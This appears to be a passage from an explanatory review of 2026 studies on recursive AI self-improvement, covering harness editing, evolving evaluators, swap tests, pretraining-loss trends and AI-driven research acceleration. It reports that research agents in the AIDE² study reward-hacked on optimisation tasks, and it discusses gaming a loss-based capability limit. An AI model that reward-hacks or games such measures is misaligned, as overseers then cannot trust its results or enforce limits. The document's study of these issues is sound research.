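*Harness²* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also withheld benchmark scores and correct answers, but gave the system specific jobs. The model's weights stayed fixed, and an editor (Claude Opus 4.8 in the main experiments) changed the harness as each job arrived.

1. The agent does the job once with its current harness.
2. The editor drafts two alternatives. One changes how the agent works, for example by making it reopen and check its files. The other adds knowledge about the subject.
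3. The agent repeats the job with each alternative.
4. The editor compares the three runs, combines the changes that seem to have helped, and the agent does the job again with the resulting harness.

The harness and any lessons then go into a library that the editor can consult on later jobs. This library is the part of the improver that changes.

The method raised the average score on all three benchmarks, for both models and both starting harnesses tested. The largest gains were 11.5 points on WorkBuddy-Bench (office, web and coding work), 4.5 on JobBench (professional tasks), where the smallest gain was 1.2, and 11.8 on a benchmark of legal work. These figures are averages over three runs, so they are more reliable than single results. However, every answer took four attempts at the job plus the editor's own work.

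The trial runs were important. When the editor revised the harness without them or the library, the coding score fell from 73.4 to 63.2 and the web score from 69.9 to 65.0. An earlier method that revised the harness for each job, without comparing alternatives in this way, scored lower than the unmodified harness in seven of twelve comparisons. An editor that can't check whether its changes work seems as likely to make the harness worse as to improve it.

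Trial runs don't show which result is correct, though. They show that one agent checked its files and another did not, and a model has to judge which behaviour serves the request. In a version with more candidates, a model chose the final output, and in one case it picked an output worth 55 points over one worth 95. Xu and colleagues also found cases where every candidate made the same wrong assumption, so comparing them could not expose it.

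The library gave some evidence of a better improver. Using a library built from more extensive exploration, the editor revised harnesses without any trial runs and still gained 0.9 points on coding, 4.4 on web work and 5.1 on office work. This is close to a swap test, since the starting harness was the same and only the stored experience differed. A library built on JobBench added less to an ordinary improvement step on WorkBuddy-Bench (0.6, 0.5 and 2.9 points), but that result is a better guide to how well stored experience transfers because the library came from different jobs.

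*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how much improvement is lost when the score is withheld. Its agent uses tools to inspect its own results, for instance by reading the figures in a spreadsheet instead of only its headings, then revises both how it works and how it checks. On a set of workflow tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 22.3% to 37.0% without benchmark feedback, while a search with access to the benchmark scores reached 42.6%. On banking tasks, the agent's rate rose from 35.1% to 49.5%, while the search reached 56.4%. The agent therefore achieved about 70% of the search's gain without access to the scores.

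That estimate may overstate the loss, because the search with access to scores used a different method and optimised the same scores that were later used to judge it. But much of the gain came from trying more than once, since choosing the best of six ordinary attempts, with no revision, already reached 31.2% and 40.5%. Letting the checking procedure change added only 1.6 and 2.4 points, and all the revisions were lost when the agent moved to the next task.

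### Replacing the evaluator during a run

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that always has an evaluator in place but can replace it with a better one. The name comes from Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis, in which each species must keep adapting because its competitors do. Each entry in the system's archive is a workspace containing agents that do tasks, evaluators that grade them, and another agent that edits the whole workspace. The system has been applied to writing scientific papers.

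1. The system freezes one reviewer for a whole period. That reviewer accepts or rejects the papers that the writers produce, and the search uses these verdicts to decide which workspaces to modify, in the manner of the Huxley-Gödel Machine.
2. The modifications produce new reviewers as well as new writers. The system tests the reviewers on papers that people have already accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the period, the reviewer with the best record on those human decisions takes over. A tie leaves the old one in place.
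4. The system deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer. It keeps the workspaces, and rescores an old writer only if the search returns to it.

The record in step 3 is a deliberately cautious one. For a reviewer e with S correct verdicts and F wrong ones, it is

$$BB(e) = \text{the 5th percentile of } \text{Beta}(1+S,\ 1+F)$$

The Beta distribution describes how plausible each accuracy is given the results so far. A reviewer that gets 9 of 10 papers right has a value of about 0.64, while one that gets 80 of 100 right has about 0.73. The second would rank higher because ten papers are too few to rule out luck.

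In a run that skipped the deletion in step 4, verdicts from retired reviewers accumulated, replacements stopped, and the search kept returning to the same workspaces.

Iacob and colleagues also tested a reviewer that never changes. By the end, it accepted all 75 of the writer's test papers, although it agreed with only 78% of the human decisions. Once a reviewer accepts everything, it can no longer distinguish one writer from another, so it can't guide the search. This is a practical reason to change the evaluator, whether or not one distrusts objectives in general.

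### What the changing evaluator achieved

In coding, the final agent solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. A similar search with fixed evaluation produced an agent that solved 75.0%, and the underlying model in a simple harness solved 68.8%. There were only 28 held-out tasks, so the agents from the two searches differ by just two solved tasks (23 and 21), and Iacob and colleagues ran each search once.

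The cause of even this small lead is uncertain. Coding has executable tests, and the evolving code reviewer only added a second signal. Every newly promoted reviewer except the last accepted more than 80% of the code that failed those tests. The last was much better, but it took over after the search had already produced its winning coder. The reviewers' verdicts therefore can't have helped the search much in identifying good code. A more plausible explanation is that work on the coder or the reviewer could help the other, since most accepted changes edited code that the two shared.

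A small experiment with the robotics task from *Hyperagents* is better replicated. The system changed the task instead of the evaluator, adding obstacles to the walking course on a schedule that people had set. In the final test, all five searches with the changing course produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five with the fixed course. The average height was 0.365 metres with the changing course, up from 0.306 metres with the fixed one.

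Papers cannot be checked with an executable test, so Iacob and colleagues had a panel of four AI reviewers evaluate the finished writers. Each reviewer judged 100 papers per writer.

| Reviewer on the panel | Papers accepted, writer from fixed-evaluator search | Papers accepted, Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer with a human-written prompt | 1% | 5% |
| Reviewer from the Hyperagents project | 12% | 40% |
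| Reviewer from fixed-evaluator search | 64% | 86% |
| Strict reviewer from the Red Queen search | 10% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 40.5% |

The search for the Red Queen writer in the table used about five times as many tokens as the baseline, but another writer from the same run reached 38.8% with roughly the baseline's token use. The Red Queen writer also leads without the system's own reviewer, averaging 43.7% to the baseline's 25.7%. However, every reviewer was a language model and no human read the papers, so their scores may reflect shared biases that human reviewers lack.

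In mathematics, the system's own grader made more difference. The Red Queen prover's proofs averaged 4.33 points out of 7, against 4.07 for a human-engineered system. Chen and colleagues point out in their audit of self-improvement studies that removing the co-evolved grader from the panel eliminates that lead, changing the scores to 4.03 and 4.08 respectively.

### Why the periods do not form one curve

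Suppose a run used the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search in its first period and the reviewer from Hyperagents in its second. If the best writer was the baseline writer in the first period and the Red Queen writer in the second, the run's acceptance rate would fall from 64% to 40%, even though all four reviewers accepted more papers from the Red Queen writer. With the reviewers in the opposite order, the acceptance rate could rise even if the writer had become worse.

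Rescaling the acceptance rates would not solve this in general. A strict reviewer and a lenient one may care about different things, so there may be no formula that converts one's rate into the other's. The safe method is to have one reviewer judge both writers. Iacob and colleagues therefore name a best writer only within each period, and they needed the fixed panel to compare writers from different periods afterwards. They can name an overall best coder or reviewer because the tests for code and the human decisions on papers stayed the same.

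The human decisions make it possible to compare successive reviewers, but Chen and colleagues note that they don't make it possible to compare the papers those reviewers grade. Of the 90 studies in the audit that call their own systems recursively self-improving, 14 let the system change its evaluator, rubric or tests, and 8 of those report no fixed outside reference, such as human decisions, that governs the changes.

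### Did the target disappear or move?

The Red Queen system changes its standard for a good paper from one period to the next, but each new standard has to outperform the old one on the same human decisions. On one reading, the fixed target is then the human labels used to check the reviewer, rather than a standard for the papers. This test is in one way stricter than the Gödel machine's, which evaluates a new utility function using the current one.

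If the system compares reviewers by their exact accuracy on N labelled papers, each new reviewer must get at least one more paper right than the last. The reviewer, and so the standard it sets, can therefore change at most N times, however long the search continues. If the system instead uses estimates that are each within 3 percentage points of the true accuracy, a new reviewer could be up to 6 points worse than the old one.

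However, human labels on human-written papers evidently don't determine how to judge machine-written ones, which are what the search is trying to improve. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search matched 88% of human decisions on held-out papers, and the strict Red Queen reviewer matched 80%. But the first accepted 86% of the Red Queen writer's papers, while the second accepted 31%.

The strict reviewer won because Iacob and colleagues had added something to the labels. The fixed-evaluator reviewer accepted AI-written papers at up to 1.9 times the rate of human ones. To counter such leniency, the system collected the AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The score became

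$$Q(e) = \tfrac{1}{2}p_{+} + \tfrac{1}{4}p_{-} + \tfrac{1}{4}r$$

Here p₊ and p₋ are the reviewer's accuracy on papers that people accepted and rejected, and r is the share of the collected AI papers that it rejects. A reviewer that is 90% accurate on accepted papers and 80% accurate on rejected ones, and that rejects 20% of the collected AI papers, scores 0.70. One that is 80% accurate on both and rejects 90% of the AI papers scores 0.825 and replaces the first, even though it agrees less with the human decisions.

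Three quarters of this score is fixed, and the last quarter changes whenever the collection of papers does. The changing part corrected a bias, and the strict reviewer then accepted human and AI papers at similar rates. But the changing part rewards every rejection, even of a good paper, and the collected papers have no human labels showing which ones deserved to be accepted.

Lin and colleagues built a version of the Red Queen system that kept changing its evaluator but had no labels, only the agent's own observations. It solved 33.7% of the workflow tasks and 41.2% of the banking tasks, compared with 31.8% and 41.2% for a comparable search that evolved only the agent. Changing the evaluator brought a small benefit on the workflow tasks and none on the banking tasks. This was another team's adaptation of the system, confined to one task at a time, and there was no version with labels to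 compare it with.

Iacob and colleagues, who designed the original system, warn that weak or biased labels would let the evaluators drift, while good ones keep the evaluators accurate but limit them to the judgments already in the labels. To go beyond those judgments, the search needs additional objectives, such as the one about AI-written papers, and someone has to decide whether those are worth pursuing.

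## Do the gains compound or level off?

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires each improvement to make later ones larger or easier to achieve. J-Zero improved through all ten of its rounds while its human-written training procedure stayed the same. A score can therefore rise for many rounds even if the method producing the gains never gets better.

### Product, accumulation, improver and compounding

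In their audit of self-improvement research, Chen and colleagues match each kind of claim to the experiment that would support it.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The product is better | The final system beats the initial one on tasks that nobody used to choose changes |
| The gains accumulate | Audited scores rise from round to round |
| The improver is better | In a swap test, the later improver produces better successors than the earlier one, from the same starting system and with the same budget |
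| The improver's gains compound | Repeated swap tests find a growing advantage |

A loop can accumulate gains in its product even if the improver stays fixed, and many useful systems work this way. An improver can also get better while scores barely rise, because the system it works on is already close to its ceiling. Chen and colleagues also ask whether the whole loop produces gains again when rerun, since a single run may have been lucky.

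### Growth depends on the scale

Let A stand for a system's ability. A simple model of how ability feeds back into its own growth is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^{p}$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which ability grows. The positive constant c sets the overall speed, and p sets how much existing ability helps. If p is 0, the system gains the same amount every year, regardless of its ability.

When p is below 1, the yearly percentage gain keeps shrinking. When p is exactly 1, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the equation reaches infinity on a particular date. This is how A grows from 1 when c is 0.5 and time is in years:

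| p | After 1 year | After 1.5 years | After 1.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.89 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.12 | 2.59 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 20 |

When p is 2, the curve reaches infinity after two years. No real system can do that, so something the equation leaves out, such as a shortage of chips, would have to slow growth first. Even when p is below 1, ability grows without limit, because the equation has no ceiling. The curve fitted to Lenski's bacteria, for instance, follows this equation with p at about −9.5, so it rises ever more slowly but never stops rising.

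The value of p also depends on the scale used to measure ability. Suppose four successive systems score 10, 20, 40 and 80. The gains are 10, 20 and 40, so progress seems to accelerate. The base-2 logarithms of these scores are 3.32, 4.32, 5.32 and 6.32, which rise by exactly 1 each time. So p is 1 on the original scale and 0 on the logarithmic scale. Both scales rank the systems in the same order, so a loop that keeps each higher-scoring system would make the same decisions with either.

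Showing that gains compound requires a stronger measure than showing that a system has improved. An ordering of versions from worse to better is enough to decide whether to keep a change. Showing that the gains are getting bigger requires comparing their sizes, such as a step from 10 to 20 with a step from 40 to 80, and an ordering doesn't determine how large either step is.

One way around this is to measure how long a fixed job takes. Suppose three successive improvers start with the same system and need 100, 60 and 30 hours to bring it to the same level. Stretching the ability scale does not change those times, so the later improvers are better at this job. Whether the gains are growing depends on how they are counted. The second improver saved 40 hours and the third saved 30 more, so the gains shrank in hours, but they grew from 40% to 50% as a share of the previous improver's time.

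### What published studies test

For the audit, Chen and colleagues searched for papers posted by 17 October 2026 whose title or abstract used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. They found 173, of which 106 had appeared since the start of September. After excluding surveys, theory and other papers without a working loop, they had 114 studies, 90 of which called their own system recursively self-improving. These are the tests that the 90 reported:

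| Test | Studies reporting it |
|---|---|
| Final system scored on tasks unused for any selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Comparison with an alternative at a matched budget | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| At least two runs of the whole loop, with audited results | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Audit across rounds | 27 of the 45 claiming accumulation (60%) |
| Swap test at a matched budget | 4 of the 26 claiming a better improver (15%) |

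Most of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver compared it with something. Seven compared a run in which the improver could change against a run in which it was frozen, as the *Darwin Gödel Machine* experiments did. This measures how much it helps to let the improver change over a whole run. It doesn't separate the improver's effect from that of the system it is improving, because the two improvers are soon working on different systems.

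The figures for testing the final system may be too high. An AI assistant proposed the first set of classifications, and a human then independently classified a random sample of 30 studies. A third reader sided with the human in 174 of their 177 disagreements. Among the 22 studies in the corrected sample that called themselves recursively self-improving, 45% used untouched tasks and 14% audited repeated runs. The counts also cover only what papers report, so the lack of a reported test doesn't mean that a system failed it.

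Some of the studies that audited their gains found that they shrank or reversed. In ECG-RSI, the error rate on the data that guided the loop fell from 39.6% to 21.3% over three rounds, but the successive gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.07 to 3.01 to 0.38 points, and results on three of them got worse in the last round. Another system, DataFoundry, performed best after two rounds, and a third round lowered its finance score from 66.1 to 58.3. These individual cases don't show how common such declines are.

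### Why a single run cannot isolate the improver

In most self-improving loops, the system and its improver change together. If round five brings a bigger gain than round one, the improver may have become better, or the system may have become easier to improve.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver, good or bad, adds 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B. If an earlier improver works on A and a later one works on B, the later one seems much better, even though they are equally good. The starting scores don't show that B is easier to improve. *Hyperagents* contained a real example: graders scored zero because of their output format, and an improver could gain a lot by fixing the format.

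It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude from shrinking gains that the improver is not getting better. Gains often shrink as a system approaches the top of its scale, and a better improver may only make them shrink more slowly. Recording more rounds of the same kind does not separate the improver's effect from the system's, because each round still pairs one improver with one system. Separating them requires testing an improver on a system it would not otherwise have worked on.

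*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports such a test. The original improver produced a new version of the system, and a separate process then rewrote the improver. The researchers had each improver work on its own copy of the new version, with the same budget, and tested both results on the same sealed data. The original improver added 4.9 points and the rewritten one 7.2. Since only the improver differed, the 2.3-point difference is evidence that the rewritten one is better, although it comes from one starting system and one budget.

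The researchers also continued both approaches for five rounds. Total gains reached 26.2 points with a changing improver and 20.7 without, and the gap widened every round. Compounding would widen the gap, but so would a constant advantage in each round. If the 2.3-point advantage had persisted through four rounds, the final gap would have been 9.2 points instead of 5.5. The advantage may have shrunk, or the better system may have had less room to improve, a problem swap tests are meant to solve. Showing that the improver's gains were growing would require a new swap test after each rewrite.

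### Seven acceptances in 99 proposals

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which rewrites an agent that does machine-learning research. The agent writes and runs code to raise a score on a given task. AIDE² tests each rewritten agent on a set of research tasks with a fixed dollar budget, grades the results on data the agent cannot see, and keeps the agent if its average grade beats the best so far.

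In eight days, AIDE² made 99 proposals and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Two further runs accepted two and four. Chen and colleagues give an example in which all 99 proposals are worthless and luck still produces about 4.2 acceptances on average, close to the average of 4.3 across the three AIDE² runs. Under the same assumptions, luck would produce seven or more acceptances about 11% of the time. Luck would also explain the whole rise in the grade if the random error had a standard deviation of about 0.03.

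The seven changes may still have been useful. Some proposals crashed and were never graded, so luck alone should have produced slightly fewer acceptances than in the example. Five of the seven came after step 20, where luck would produce only about 1.5 on average, but such a pattern is easy to find after the fact in the most successful of three runs. The count is weak evidence because useful and useless proposals can produce similar numbers of acceptances.

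Tests on benchmarks not used for selection are much stronger evidence. Srikanth and colleagues compared the starting agent, the best agents at steps 47 and 85, and a production agent that people had developed over two years.

| Agent | Programming contests | Machine-learning competitions | Weather forecasting | Research codebases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 | 0.678 | 0.262 | 15.0% |
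| Step 47 | 1,713 | 0.730 | 0.798 | 19.7% |
| Step 85 | 1,790 | 0.722 | 0.793 | 19.9% |
| Human-developed agent | 1,511 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 19.6% |

Both discovered agents beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks. We would not expect this if AIDE² had only kept agents that scored well by luck, because the luck would not carry over to new tasks. The weather result is the least precise because it comes from three attempts at one task and the starting agent's results varied widely.

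The discovered agents also did less reward hacking on a separate set of tasks, in which they had to write faster low-level routines. The researchers inserted these routines into real training programs to check whether they were still faster. The reward-hacking rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% at step 85, although AIDE² had not selected for less reward hacking.

Between steps 47 and 85, the selection grade kept reaching new highs, but only the contest score improved clearly. The other three measures changed by less than their margins of error. By these measures, most of the improvement in the product came by the middle of the run.

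The human-developed agent proposed all 99 rewrites, so none of this tests whether a discovered agent is a better improver. To test that, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test. They started from the agent discovered at step 47 and had either that agent or the human-developed one do the rewriting, in three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grade was 0.780 with the discovered agent as improver and 0.782 with the human-developed one. Runs with the discovered agent got close to their final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-developed one. The discovered agent may therefore improve agents faster, but the runs varied too much to tell, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They say more runs would be prohibitively expensive.

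### An explicit measure in frontier training

The largest AI companies have an explicit measure of progress in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, researchers look up the probability pᵢ that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

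This loss, also called log-perplexity, is 0.92 if a model gives every correct token a probability of 40%, and 0.69 if it gives each one 50%. Training lowers the loss on the training text, and researchers also measure it on text the model wasn't trained on.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) published the company's held-out losses and argued that AI developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. The loss fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to 0.91 with GPT-4, and has since gone below 0.8 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026).

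In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the data. They report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The choice of scale matters little because the losses cover a narrow range. For a model with a loss of 0.9, the later rate is about 6.6 times the earlier one if measured by perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss), and 7.6 times if measured by the typical probability of the correct token.

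Another reason for caution is that the held-out text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. OpenAI admits the sample is small, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens, and the figures may not correct for that. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which the post describes as possible but unlikely. Raschka wants the losses plotted against training compute, because a plot against time cannot separate the effect of better methods from that of more spending.

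The loss also doesn't measure much of what makes a model useful. It barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, so tracking it alone would have shown a plateau while reasoning improved greatly. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. In reply, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and named this omission as a drawback of basing a limit on loss.

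Basing a limit on loss would also give companies a reason to game the measurement. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch a trick this obvious, but they expect subtler versions to be harder to detect.

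Progress can also speed up once and then continue at a steady, faster rate. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. Two straight lines fit those three measures best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the ordinary ones. If the gains were compounding, the line for reasoning models would curve upwards.

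### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

OpenAI's loss data do not show who or what produced the improvements. The most direct evidence on that comes from another company and uses a different measure. It is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on internal data, staff surveys and interviews. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, which implies that Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without that assistance.

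The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

METR measured capability with an internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks. More than one growth pattern fits the data. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted the graph with a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. If this fit is right, part of the apparent doubling comes from a single increase in model size. The remaining 1.63-fold increase is still an acceleration, but it is too recent to show whether the pace will keep increasing.

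### Can research speed itself up?

The case for compounding starts with an estimate of how much AI already speeds up software progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and its software efficiency, so their growth rates add up. If each had contributed one unit of growth a year, the total would be two. For the total to double to four while compute still contributed one, software would have to contribute three, triple its earlier rate. Cotra uses a range of two to three times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

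Software research needs labour and also compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally:

$$\text{research output} = \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

If experiment compute stays on its old path, tripling output requires nine times as much labour, and doubling it requires four times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report their own speed-up as about twelvefold. Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

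The tenfold figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If the true acceleration is 1.4 times instead of 2, software has to improve only 1.8 times as fast, which takes about 3.2 times as much labour. If labour counts for a quarter of research output instead of half, tripling the output takes 81 times as much labour.

Ideas also get harder to find. Srikanth and colleagues give this as a reason for building AIDE², since research spending has long brought diminishing returns and a research agent that improves itself might counteract them. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes the feedback loop as three links: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. A version of the growth equation with these links is

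$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^{\,1 + ab - h}$$

Here A is software efficiency, with hardware held fixed. Doubling A multiplies AI research labour by 2ᵃ, and doubling labour multiplies research output by 2ᵇ. The exponent h measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, so after each doubling of A, the next 1% improvement takes 2ʰ times as much research output. A's percentage growth rate rises only if ab is greater than h. With a at 1 and b at 0.5, as in Cotra's model, p = 1 + ab − h is 1.2 if h is 0.3 and 0.8 if h is 0.7. AI is improving itself in both cases, but in the second, A's growth rate keeps falling.

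The value of b may also fall as labour becomes plentiful, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run. Suppose thinking and running experiments each take half of a research project's time. Making the thinking ten times as fast would make the whole project only 1.8 times as fast, and even instant thinking would only double its speed. If extra labour is making software at Anthropic improve two and a half to three times as fast, experiments cannot be this much of a bottleneck. But if the 1.4 estimate is right, the required speed-up is 1.8 times, which this bottleneck would allow.

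Davidson accepts the doubling and thinks it rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. But if experiments originally took a quarter of the time and can't be sped up, research could be three times faster today and still never exceed four times its original speed. Davidson therefore considers a compute bottleneck plausible later and an intelligence explosion far from inevitable. Davidson does, however, expect AI to automate AI research sooner than before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives more weight to METR's finding of no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns so far. That finding is evidence against an immediate slowdown, but a bottleneck that has not yet taken effect would be hard to observe.

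Hardware also matters because some algorithms give their full benefit only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of one that saves 10% in a small run but quadruples efficiency in a run 100,000 times larger. If companies measure software progress at the larger size, they credit software with gains that also required more compute. Such gains might not continue in a loop that improved only its software. Davidson expects the distortion to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before the size of their training runs has changed much. That is a guess about internal practice, and Davidson calls on the companies to publish the data that would test it.
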